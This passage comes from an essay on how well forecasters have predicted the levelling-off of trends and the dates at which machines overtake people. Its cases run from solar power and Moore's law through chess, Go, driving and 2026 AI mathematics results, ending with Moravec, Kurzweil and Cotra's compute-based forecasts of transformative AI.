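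A levelised cost doesn't account for how the value of electricity changes with the time of day. Suppose a solar plant produces power for $44 and sells it at midday for $25, while a gas plant produces it for $70 and sells it in the evening for $90. The solar plant has the lower levelised cost but loses money. Prices like these are becoming more common as a glut of midday power has spread from Asia to Brazil and much of Europe, according to Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026).

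Including batteries makes the comparison fairer. Dardour and colleagues estimate that solar plants at good sites, with enough batteries to deliver electricity 95% of the time, produced power for less than $85 per megawatt-hour in 2025, down from more than $100 in 2020. That is cheaper than gas power where gas is expensive, but Germany and Japan have few very sunny sites. Batteries that store power for a few hours also can't carry it from summer to winter, and Naam notes that Germany's solar output in December is a fifth of its June output.

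### The slowdown of 2026

Solar installations are now falling. Øvrebø (2026) reports in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* that the IEA expects the world to add 547 GW this year, down from 634 GW in 2025 by its latest count. The IEA considers this the first decline in over a decade, while the consultancy GlobalData dates the last one to 2018, according to Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026). The main cause is a reform in China that makes solar companies sell their power on the open market, at much lower prices. In several large markets, operators also have to switch plants off more often to avoid overloading the grid.

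This time forecasters roughly predicted the slowdown in solar. pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reports that the IEA had predicted a slight slowdown between 2026 and 2028, and Kumar's *Global Solar Additions Set for First Decline in 2026* reports that S&P Global had predicted a fall in 2026. Unlike the earlier projections, these included specific causes.

A rough calculation shows why saturation matters now but did not in 2010. According to Dardour and colleagues, the average new solar plant produces 16% of what it would at constant full power, so its peak output is about six times its average. Once solar supplies 16% of a country's electricity, panels at full power can meet the country's entire average demand. Beyond that point, new panels mostly add surplus midday power unless people store it or shift their consumption.

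Solar supplied 0.15% of the world's electricity in 2010, according to the Breakthrough Institute, so it could grow a hundredfold before reaching 16%. By 2025 it supplied more than 8%, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026), which left room for about one more doubling below that ceiling. Cheap batteries will raise the ceiling, and it may prove as movable as the limits experts set for optical lithography. The IEA and the research firm BloombergNEF both expect annual installations to start growing again in 2027, but to reach only 632 GW and 658 GW respectively by 2030, about the level of 2025.

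### Birth rates and Moore's law

United Nations demographers have often predicted that falling birth rates would soon level off. Astral Codex Ten ranks this third among premature predictions of a levelling-off, behind those for solar power and an S-curve that researchers fitted to AI task lengths in early 2026. Until about 2000, the UN assumed that every country's fertility would settle near 2.1 children per woman, and then for some years near 1.85. In the 2010s it still projected that South Korea's rate would rise gradually from about 1.3, but the rate had fallen to 0.72 by 2023.

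The demographers had some evidence for a recovery. Fertility in several European countries, such as Sweden and the Czech Republic, rose after a low around 2000, partly because women had postponed births rather than given them up. South Korea's rate has also risen slightly since 2023, so fertility may finally be levelling off there. The UN's mistake was to treat a recovery in some countries as the norm for all.

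Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, proposed a doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed it to every two years. People have predicted its end for decades. In 1999 the Intel engineer Paul Packan warned in *Science* that the industry would soon face problems with no known solution, including insulating layers only a few atoms thick. Chip makers solved them by changing the insulating material in 2007 and the shape of the transistor a few years later.

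Later announcements were closer to the truth. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, declared Moore's law dead in 2022. Nvidia's largest chip had 15 billion transistors in 2016 and 80 billion in 2022, doubling every two and a half years. Growth has slowed but not stopped, while by some estimates the cost of a single transistor has hardly fallen since the early 2010s, so whether Moore's law is over depends on which of the two is measured.

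### Levelling-offs that did come

A processor's clock speed, the number of steps it performs per second, did stop growing exponentially. Desktop chips went from about 100 megahertz in 1994 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, doubling roughly every two years. Intel then cancelled its planned 4-gigahertz chip. The fastest desktop chips today reach about 6 gigahertz in short bursts, whereas the old trend would have taken them to thousands of gigahertz.

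Heat was the reason, and engineers could calculate it in advance. The power that a transistor uses is roughly proportional to

C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. For decades, each new generation shrank transistors by about 30%, which cut C and V by 30% each. Engineers could then raise the speed by 40% and fit twice as many transistors into the same area without producing more heat. By the early 2000s they could no longer lower the voltage much, because transistors would have leaked too much current when switched off. At a constant voltage, the same step doubles the heat.

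Pat Gelsinger of Intel warned in 2001 that chips would be as hot as a nuclear reactor within the decade if the trend continued. Three years later the industry stopped pursuing faster clocks and used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip. A forecast that Moore's law was also ending would have been wrong.

The speed record for jet aircraft has stood at about 3,500 kilometres per hour since 1976, when the American SR-71 spy plane set it. If the record had kept rising as fast as it did between 1945 and 1976, it would now be almost 30,000 kilometres per hour, faster than a satellite in low orbit. Astral Codex Ten argues that a good engineer could have worked out the limit of the engines, and a good economist could have seen that no country would pay to develop the next kind. This is an explanation after the fact rather than a forecast made at the time.

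Nuclear power in the 1970s grew about as fast as solar and wind have recently, then levelled off. Way and colleagues point out that solar power became cheaper as it spread, while nuclear power did not. A forecaster who watched costs as well as capacity would have had some warning of the levelling-off.

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price used a curve-crossing argument to predict that growth in the number of scientists would level off. That number had been doubling every ten to fifteen years, much faster than the population. At that pace it would increase another hundredfold in less than a century, leaving more scientists than people, so growth had to slow before then.

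Growth in research did slow down, at least in the United States, where research spending reached about 2.8% of national income in 1964 and did not rise clearly above that for some fifty years. Worldwide, however, the number of researchers was still growing by about 3% a year between 2014 and 2018, roughly three times as fast as the population, and only a little more than one person in a thousand was a researcher. The old pace had to end because the number of people is finite, but that limit left the date uncertain by many decades.

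### How long does an unexplained trend last?

A forecaster who knows of no physical limit, finite pool or policy change that would end a trend can fall back on assuming it will last about as long again as it already has. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, recommends this rule, known as Lindy's law, to people who regard AI progress as a complete mystery.

The rule follows from assuming that we are observing the trend at a random moment in its life. Suppose it has lasted n years, and this is a fraction F of its total lifetime, so that the total is n/F. If every value of F between 0 and 1 is equally likely, we can work out the probability that the trend lasts at least s more years:

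1. The trend lasts that long if n/F is at least n + s.
2. That is the same as F being at most n/(n + s).
3. Since F is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability is n/(n + s).

Alexander dates the current period of AI progress from 2019, so it has lasted seven years (n = 7). The probability that the trend continues for at least s more years is n/(n + s), which is 7/9, or 78%, for two more years and 50% for seven more.

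Seven years is the median remaining time. Under this formula, very long lifetimes are so common that the average is infinite. Squaring the formula makes the average seven years and raises the chance that the trend ends within two years to about 40%. Both versions fit the slogan "about as long again".

The answer also depends on when the trend began. If AI's trend started in 2012, when neural networks began winning image-recognition contests, the chance that it ends within two years is 2/16, or 12.5%. If it started in late 2024, with the first models trained to reason at length before answering, the chance is 50%. People also tend to ask how long a trend will last once it has become famous, not at a random moment, and that may be late in the trend.

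The most serious objection is that the rule takes no account of what people know. Way and colleagues found that solar output had grown by an average of 44% a year for thirty years, so the trend dates from about 1990. In 2002 the rule would have given solar growth only an 8% chance of stopping within a year, a much better forecast than the IEA's flat lines. By 2025 that chance had fallen to less than 3%, even though China had just changed its pricing rules and midday power was already in surplus. The rule would also have given the growth of clock speeds a 9% chance of ending within three years of Gelsinger's warning, though engineers who had done the heat calculation had good reason to put it much higher.

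## How well have people predicted when machines would overtake them?

Human ability changes slowly, so a forecast that machines will overtake people depends mostly on how fast machines improve. Bobby Fischer's chess rating peaked at 2,785 in 1972, and Magnus Carlsen set the record of 2,882 in 2014, a gain of about two points a year. Chess programs gained about fifty points a year in the 1970s and 1980s.

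### Chess

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, announced in a 1957 lecture that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create", as Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) recounts. *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* quotes the version published in 1958, which forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it. The lecture contained four predictions, as Simon (1998) later reminded a colleague, and another was that a computer would prove an important new mathematical theorem in the same period. Simon and Newell cited the speed of recent research, but the field was only a few years old and they had no series of chess results to extend.

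In 1968 the Scottish chess champion David Levy bet several AI researchers that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 by defeating Chess 4.7, the strongest program of the time, though he lost one game. In 1989 the program Deep Thought beat him 4–0.

Most of these programs chose a move by looking ahead. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking one half-move (one move by one side) further would multiply the number of positions to examine by 35. Alpha-beta pruning skips lines of play that can't affect the choice, and at best it cuts this factor to the square root of 35, or about 6. In the early 1980s Ken Thompson of Bell Labs had copies of the program Belle play each other at different search depths. Going from four half-moves to five added more than 300 rating points, but going from eight to nine added only about 120, and each step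 took about six times as much computing as the one before.

Strength therefore rose more slowly than the logarithm of computing power, but it still climbed steadily from year to year because computers kept getting exponentially faster. The ratings below are approximate and come from different pools of players.

| Year | Program | Approximate rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Mac Hack | 1,400 |
| 1978 | Chess 4.7 | 2,000 |
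| 1983 | Belle | 2,250 |
| 1988 | Deep Thought | 2,550 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | 2,850 |

A line through the 1967 and 1983 ratings rises 53 points a year and reaches 2,800, roughly world champion Garry Kasparov's level, in about 1993. In 1989, Ray Kurzweil assumed 45 points a year and predicted 1998. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½–2½ in May 1997. Under Mullins's 30% rule, Kurzweil's date counts as a hit and 1993 as a near miss. Simon and Newell were about thirty years too early.

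Some people much closer to the game made worse predictions than the trend lines did. Kasparov said in 1988 that no computer would beat a grandmaster in a tournament before 2000, and Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen later that year. Deep Thought's engineers instead overestimated how much faster hardware would help. In 1990 they projected that a machine a thousand times faster would have a rating of about 3,400, or about 200 points for each extra half-move. Deep Blue was about 280 times as fast, enough for a little over three extra half-moves, and it gained only about 100 points for each. Six games against Kasparov are a small sample, but Thompson's experiments would have suggested such a shortfall.

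IBM's money also affected the date. By building hundreds of special chips, IBM increased speed 280-fold in nine years, which is a doubling every thirteen months. If speed had doubled every two years, the same gain would have taken until about 2004. In 2006 the program Deep Fritz, running on a computer anyone could buy, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik.

Deep Blue could only play chess, although Newell, Shaw and Simon had written in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human thought.

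### Go

After Deep Blue's win, the board game Go still seemed much harder for computers than chess, since a player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position. The astrophysicist Piet Hut, a Go enthusiast, told *The New York Times* in 1997 that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that Go programs had been improving by about one dan (a rank in the game) a year and, at that rate, might beat the champion in about a decade. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best programs, also guessed ten years that year.

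AlphaGo, a program by Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, 4–1 in March 2016.

Earlier Go programs judged a position mainly by playing many semi-random games from it to the end. AlphaGo added two neural networks. One, trained on 30 million positions from games between strong players, suggested which moves were worth examining. The other, trained on games AlphaGo played against itself, estimated who was winning. In DeepMind's tests, the strongest earlier program was rated about 1,930 on the company's own scale, and AlphaGo, running on a single machine, about 2,890. Spreading AlphaGo over more than a thousand processors added only 250 points. Most of the jump therefore came from the new method, although training the networks would not have been practical without the fast chips of the 2010s.

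Bostrom and Coulom had extrapolated from the older method's progress. Performance then improved in one large step, as it did for the technologies that Sood and Tellis studied, and the trend in the preceding years did not indicate it.

### Radiologists and drivers

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss. In 2025 Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* that American hospitals had offered a record 1,208 radiology training places that year, 4% more than in 2024. Radiologists earned about $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015.

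Programs did match radiologists at spotting particular diseases on particular kinds of scan. Hinton had forecast the performance of what Kott and Perconti would call a component, but he drew a conclusion about a whole job. By one estimate that Mousa cites, radiologists spend a little over a third of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as talking to patients and other doctors. Regulators and insurers usually also require a doctor to sign off on the result. Faster reading may even increase the demand for radiologists if doctors order more scans, as efficient engines increased the demand for coal. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

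Companies made similar forecasts about driving. Ford promised in 2016 to have cars without steering wheels in ride services by 2021. Elon Musk predicted in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million driverless taxis on the road in 2020. Ford closed its driverless-car venture in 2022, and Tesla began a small taxi service in 2025, with an employee in each car.

Waymo, a sister company of Google, got further. It opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and was selling more than 250,000 rides a week by the spring of 2025. Its researchers reported that over 56.7 million miles its cars had about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same cities. On that measure, Waymo's cars have overtaken human drivers in the places where they operate, but people still do almost all the driving.

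It takes a great deal of driving to show that a car is safer than a person. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND worked out how much, using a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for American drivers. A car that is exactly as dangerous as a person has a probability of

e^(−1.09 × m / 100)

of covering m million miles without a death. The probability falls below 5% at 275 million miles, so a fleet needs to drive that far without a death before anyone can be 95% confident that it is no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than twelve years. Musk's forecast left no time for this.

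### Mathematics in 2026

Computers took far longer than the ten years Simon and Newell predicted to prove an important new theorem. By the mid-2020s, AI researchers had become much more cautious, at least about the hardest problems. The research project AI Impacts regularly surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences, and *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the results of its 2024 survey. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the survey's median date for AI to solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054. The Millennium Prizes offer a million dollars for each of seven famous problems, of which mathematicians had solved only one.

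AI solved another problem in September 2026, when OpenAI's internal model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. The median forecast was 28 years too late, while Mullins's rule would have allowed an error of nine years.

The Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The hypothesis is that all the non-trivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers, lie on a single line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude, the company's AI model, failed to prove it that summer but raised the proven minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest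 problem* judged that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that by October AI had proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, in which the zeros stay a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis, found with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers and announced the next day that it was valid.

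Forecasters could not have predicted the date of this proof by extrapolating the share of zeros shown to lie on the line, because even a proof that 100% of them do, in the sense of a limit, would leave room for exceptions. They had to guess how well a model's skill at solved problems would carry over to unsolved ones. Todd had expected a larger gap in performance between the two, and gave AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

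Other experts were less pessimistic than the 2024 survey, but still cautious. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert on a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. If the chance is the same every year, 60% over fifteen years means about 6% in the first year, which is when the solution came. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a much more optimistic forecast of 60% for 2025 itself, which missed by only about nine months.

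Surveys of researchers have sometimes been more accurate. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 2016 survey's dates for 32 milestones about six years later and judged the experts' overall view of progress "just right". But the answers can change a lot between surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was thirteen years earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 survey.

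### Forecasts of test scores

Graders can score forecasts within a year or two when the forecasts are about benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems for AI. Starting in late 2024, AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, most of them fairly new to AI research, and the research group Epoch AI helped score the results. Half of the forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

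| Measure | Before the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
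| Americans who named technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast was good partly because of when people made it. OpenAI's o3 scored 24% in December 2024, while the survey was running, and *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that this already exceeded earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025.

Forecasts made during 2025 for 2026 were much less accurate. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of problems from programming contests, Todd predicted 23% for the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year before that.

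Todd found that superforecasters, people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, underestimated progress most, along with the general public. AI experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests assuming that what they promise in six months will take six to eighteen. The record looks worse in the AI Forecast Ledger, where four of the five settled forecasts were wrong. These include Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and one by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that it would write 90% of code that year. But the site collects the most publicized predictions, so it is weak evidence of how accurate company leaders usually are.

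Superforecasters may be no less accurate than experts in general. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, on topics including AI, climate, pandemics and nuclear weapons. Both groups underestimated the pace of AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

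Forecasts about the wider economy have been more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by 2026, and Todd reports that there have been none. An older analysis of forecasts on the website Metaculus, published by the foundation Open Philanthropy, found a similar split, with forecasters underestimating progress on benchmarks and overestimating other indicators, including economic ones to a lesser extent.

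Revenue is the exception, having grown faster than forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, and according to Todd they passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast progress, put the largest AI company's annual revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Revenue can grow that fast without much effect on GDP, since $100 billion is only about 0.3% of the American economy.

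### Did forecasters ignore the trend lines or misread them?

Respondents' forecasts for Cybench were 20 points too low. Epoch AI read the reasons they gave and found that many had not extended the existing trend and had simply thought the test looked hard.

Todd used trends, but gives two reasons for misreading them. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd could not tell in early 2025 whether the faster pace would last, so many of the forecasts fell between the old trend and the new one. Todd also thought about scores in percentage points rather than on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%.

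A plain logarithmic scale stops working near the top, because a score of 60% can't double. Odds avoid this problem because they have no upper limit. A score of 20% means odds of 0.25 (one problem solved for every four failed), and a score of 80% means odds of 4. If the odds grow exponentially, the score follows a logistic curve that levels off toward 100%.

The best score on FrontierMath was 2% in late 2024, or odds of 0.02. A year later the odds were 0.69, a 34-fold increase. Nine more months of growth at that rate would have raised them to about 9.6, or a score of about 90%. The actual score in September 2026 was 94%. The table compares the 90% projection with other ways of extending the same record to that date.

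| Starting score in late 2024 | Adding the same number of points per year | Multiplying the odds by the same factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (before o3) | 70% | 91% |
| 24% (o3) | 53% | 55% |

The odds method comes close only when the line starts before o3. When it starts from o3's score, which OpenAI announced in the same month, the two methods give nearly the same forecast, about 40 points too low. For this benchmark, the starting point mattered at least as much as the scale. Still, every line in the table gives a higher score for September than Todd's 32% for the end of the year.

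Short trends can also point the wrong way. Since 2024, Metaculus has run contests between AI programs and professional forecasters on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the best AI team's scores against the professionals, where zero means a tie. In four successive quarters up to mid-2025, the scores were −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0, so a line through them would have shown the programs falling further behind. The score was −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer, when the difference was far too small to be statistically significant.

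According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), people who extend trend lines had long expected AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. They were looking at a test called ForecastBench. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably drawn level with skilled people on that test, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, a forecaster who had written a year earlier that the best models could not compete, now thinks they are close. In a different test, the Metaculus contest, four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual program.

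## Why did forecasts based on the brain's computing power miss the date?

General intelligence has no rating like the one in chess, where anyone could extend the trend in computers' ratings to the world champion's. Some forecasters have used computing power instead, because engineers can measure it and it has grown exponentially for decades. They estimate how much computation a human brain performs, extend the trend in how much computation people can afford, and find the year when the trend reaches the estimate. The amount a brain performs stays the same, so the doubtful premises are that the same unit can measure computation in brains and computers, and that a machine with enough computation will do what a brain does.

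### Moravec and Kurzweil

The roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because programmers had already written software that did similar work. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain*, reached an estimate in three steps:

1. The retina looks for edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each of these detections, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second.
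3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 trillion instructions a second.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue's chips did the equivalent of 3 trillion instructions a second, about a thirtieth of that estimate, and he thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

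He then predicted that a $1,000 computer would be that fast in the 2020s. At the end of the 1990s, a $1,600 laptop ran more than 500 million instructions a second, according to Moravec's *Rise of the Robots*. A machine at that price would be 200,000 times as fast by about 2017 if speeds doubled every year, 2025 if they doubled every 18 months, and 2034 if they doubled every two years.

The middle case came true in January 2025, when Nvidia began selling a graphics card that performs about 100 trillion operations a second for $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1998 money. But the card has 32 gigabytes of memory, some 3,000 times less than the roughly 100 terabytes Moravec thought the brain stored. A computer with such a card also can't do most of what a person can. Moravec had allowed time for that, since he expected robots to start rivalling human intelligence only by 2050.

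His date had moved a long way before it settled there. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recorded the changes.

| When he made the estimate | Operations per second to match the brain | Machine he had in mind | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A project on the scale of the Apollo programme | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer like those of the weapons laboratories | Late 1990s |
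| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

His estimate of the brain's computing power grew a hundredfold, but his predicted date moved mainly because he switched to cheaper machines. He reasoned that no one would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of people were available. In 2003 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers, for about $6 million, into a machine that could do 10 trillion operations a second, his 1980s estimate for the whole brain. Robotics researchers could not use it, so it tested only his forecast of computing power.

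Moravec theorized that AI improves as fast as its researchers get better hardware. In a 1998 exchange on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether progress would then speed up if a few researchers got supercomputers and everyone else lost their jobs. AI companies have since done something similar by training single models on many thousands of chips. Moravec had described why this makes economic sense. A company can train a program once and sell a copy to every customer, so an expensive machine produces far more than one artificial person.

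The futurist Ray Kurzweil used a figure 200 times Moravec's. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 20,000 trillion calculations per second. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed by about 2020. In that year the same sum, adjusted for inflation, bought a graphics card that did 36 trillion operations per second, less than 1/500 of his figure.

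Kurzweil's forecast of what this computing power would lead to looks much better. He predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. In a 2025 experiment, judges who chatted for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took the program for the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor requires interviews lasting hours, so he has not won it yet. But GPT-4.5 ran in a data centre, so its success had little to do with the price of a home computer.

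### Cotra's six anchors

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the computation needed to run a mind, but training one takes far more, at least with current methods. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 10²³ operations to train. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, therefore estimated when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model. She called a model transformative if its many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

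Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) compared the training of transformative AI (TAI) with six biological quantities, which she called anchors. The table gives the medians and weights from Epoch AI's outline of her report.

| Anchor | Assumption about training | Operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About as efficient as a child growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
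| Genome | As many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six were far too low.

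For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied the brain's 10¹⁵ operations a second by 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, to get 10²⁴ operations. She raised this about a thousandfold because AI systems are trained on much more data than people learn from. GPT-3, for example, was trained on about as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes. She then raised the estimate again and gave it little weight, since several companies could already have paid for such a training run and none had produced anything transformative.

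For the evolution anchor, she assumed that the average ancestor had the brain of a tiny worm called a nematode, which performed about 10⁴ operations a second. With 10²¹ such animals alive at any time for 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is about 10⁴¹ operations.

The three horizon anchors come from one formula:

training operations = F × H × N

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience, which Cotra set at about ten times the brain's. N is the number of examples it must learn from, which grows with the size of the network. H is the horizon, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change has made the model better. A model that answers customers' calls may get useful feedback within seconds, but one learning to run a research project may not get it for months. Cotra considered horizons from one second to several years plausible and called the horizon's length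 her biggest source of uncertainty.

Three trends then determined when a developer could afford the training:

- The price of computation halves every two and a half years, until it has fallen a millionfold.
- Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years from 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the richest country.
- Better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years.

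Effective compute is the computation used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient, a training run of the same size counts as three times as much effective compute. Multiplied together, Cotra's three trends make effective compute grow by a factor of about 2.5 a year. She estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100.

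### Two revisions

In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040 and raised the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She had come to think that a model able to do most AI research would be enough, because it could speed up the remaining work, and that such a model would need less training with slow feedback. Her 2020 estimate of the price of computation had also been almost ten times too high. With computation growing 2.5 times a year, that error made her forecast only two and a half years too late.

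Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added the effect of AI speeding up AI research in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). He estimated that AI able to do every cognitive task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. According to the abstract published by Open Philanthropy, his median estimate was that developers would close that gap in three years as research sped up. According to Scott Alexander, including this speedup moved the median forecast for human-level AI from 2053 to 2043.

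### How fast did effective compute grow?

No one can score Cotra's median yet. Under Mullins's 30% rule, it will count as a hit if transformative AI arrives between about 2042 and 2062. Alexander no longer finds the median plausible and says most current forecasts fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. But the growth rates behind Cotra's date can already be checked. To do this, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026) uses John Crox's comparison of Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions with data that Epoch AI has since collected.

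Cotra correctly assumed that AI would improve mainly because developers trained larger models on more computation, which many researchers doubted at the time. She was also about right on how much companies would spend and how fast the price of computation would fall. Her large error was in algorithmic progress, which ran at about 200% a year rather than the roughly 30% she had assumed. She also didn't account for developers letting their training runs last longer. In all, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year.

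Alexander contrasts this with 3.6-fold growth in Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts. That number is probably a slip, because he also gives 3.6 as the actual growth in physical computation, before any gains from algorithms, and Cotra's own trends give 2.5. The table shows how long effective compute would take to grow a trillionfold, which is roughly the increase from GPT-3 to the middle of Cotra's anchors.

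| Assumption | Yearly growth | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's long-run trends | 2.5-fold | 31 |
| The figure that Alexander attributes to her | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Cotra's trends with the actual growth in physical computation | 4.8-fold | 18 |
| Cotra's trends with the actual algorithmic progress | 5.6-fold | 16 |
| Actual growth in both | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Counting from 2020, a wait of 31 years ends in 2051, almost exactly Cotra's median, and a wait of 12 years ends in 2032. The error in algorithmic progress was larger, but correcting only the error in physical computation would have shortened the wait almost as much. The table somewhat overstates the error in physical computation, because Cotra expected spending to jump before 2025 and applied her slower trend only afterwards.

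At the faster pace, the choice of anchor has little effect on the forecast date. Effective compute would have reached the lifetime anchor in 2025, though no industrial revolution occurred, and would reach the evolution anchor in 2038. The anchors differ by a factor of ten trillion, but their dates are only 13 years apart. This projection assumes that growth continues at the same rate, which depends on money and chips.

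Crox found that Davidson's model, with Epoch AI's numbers, gives human-level AI in about 2030. Faster growth alone moves the model's central scenario from about 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift comes from lowering the estimated requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³². That lower estimate rests on a judgement, much harder to check than a growth rate, that the AI of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks.

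### Why the study of image classifiers misled

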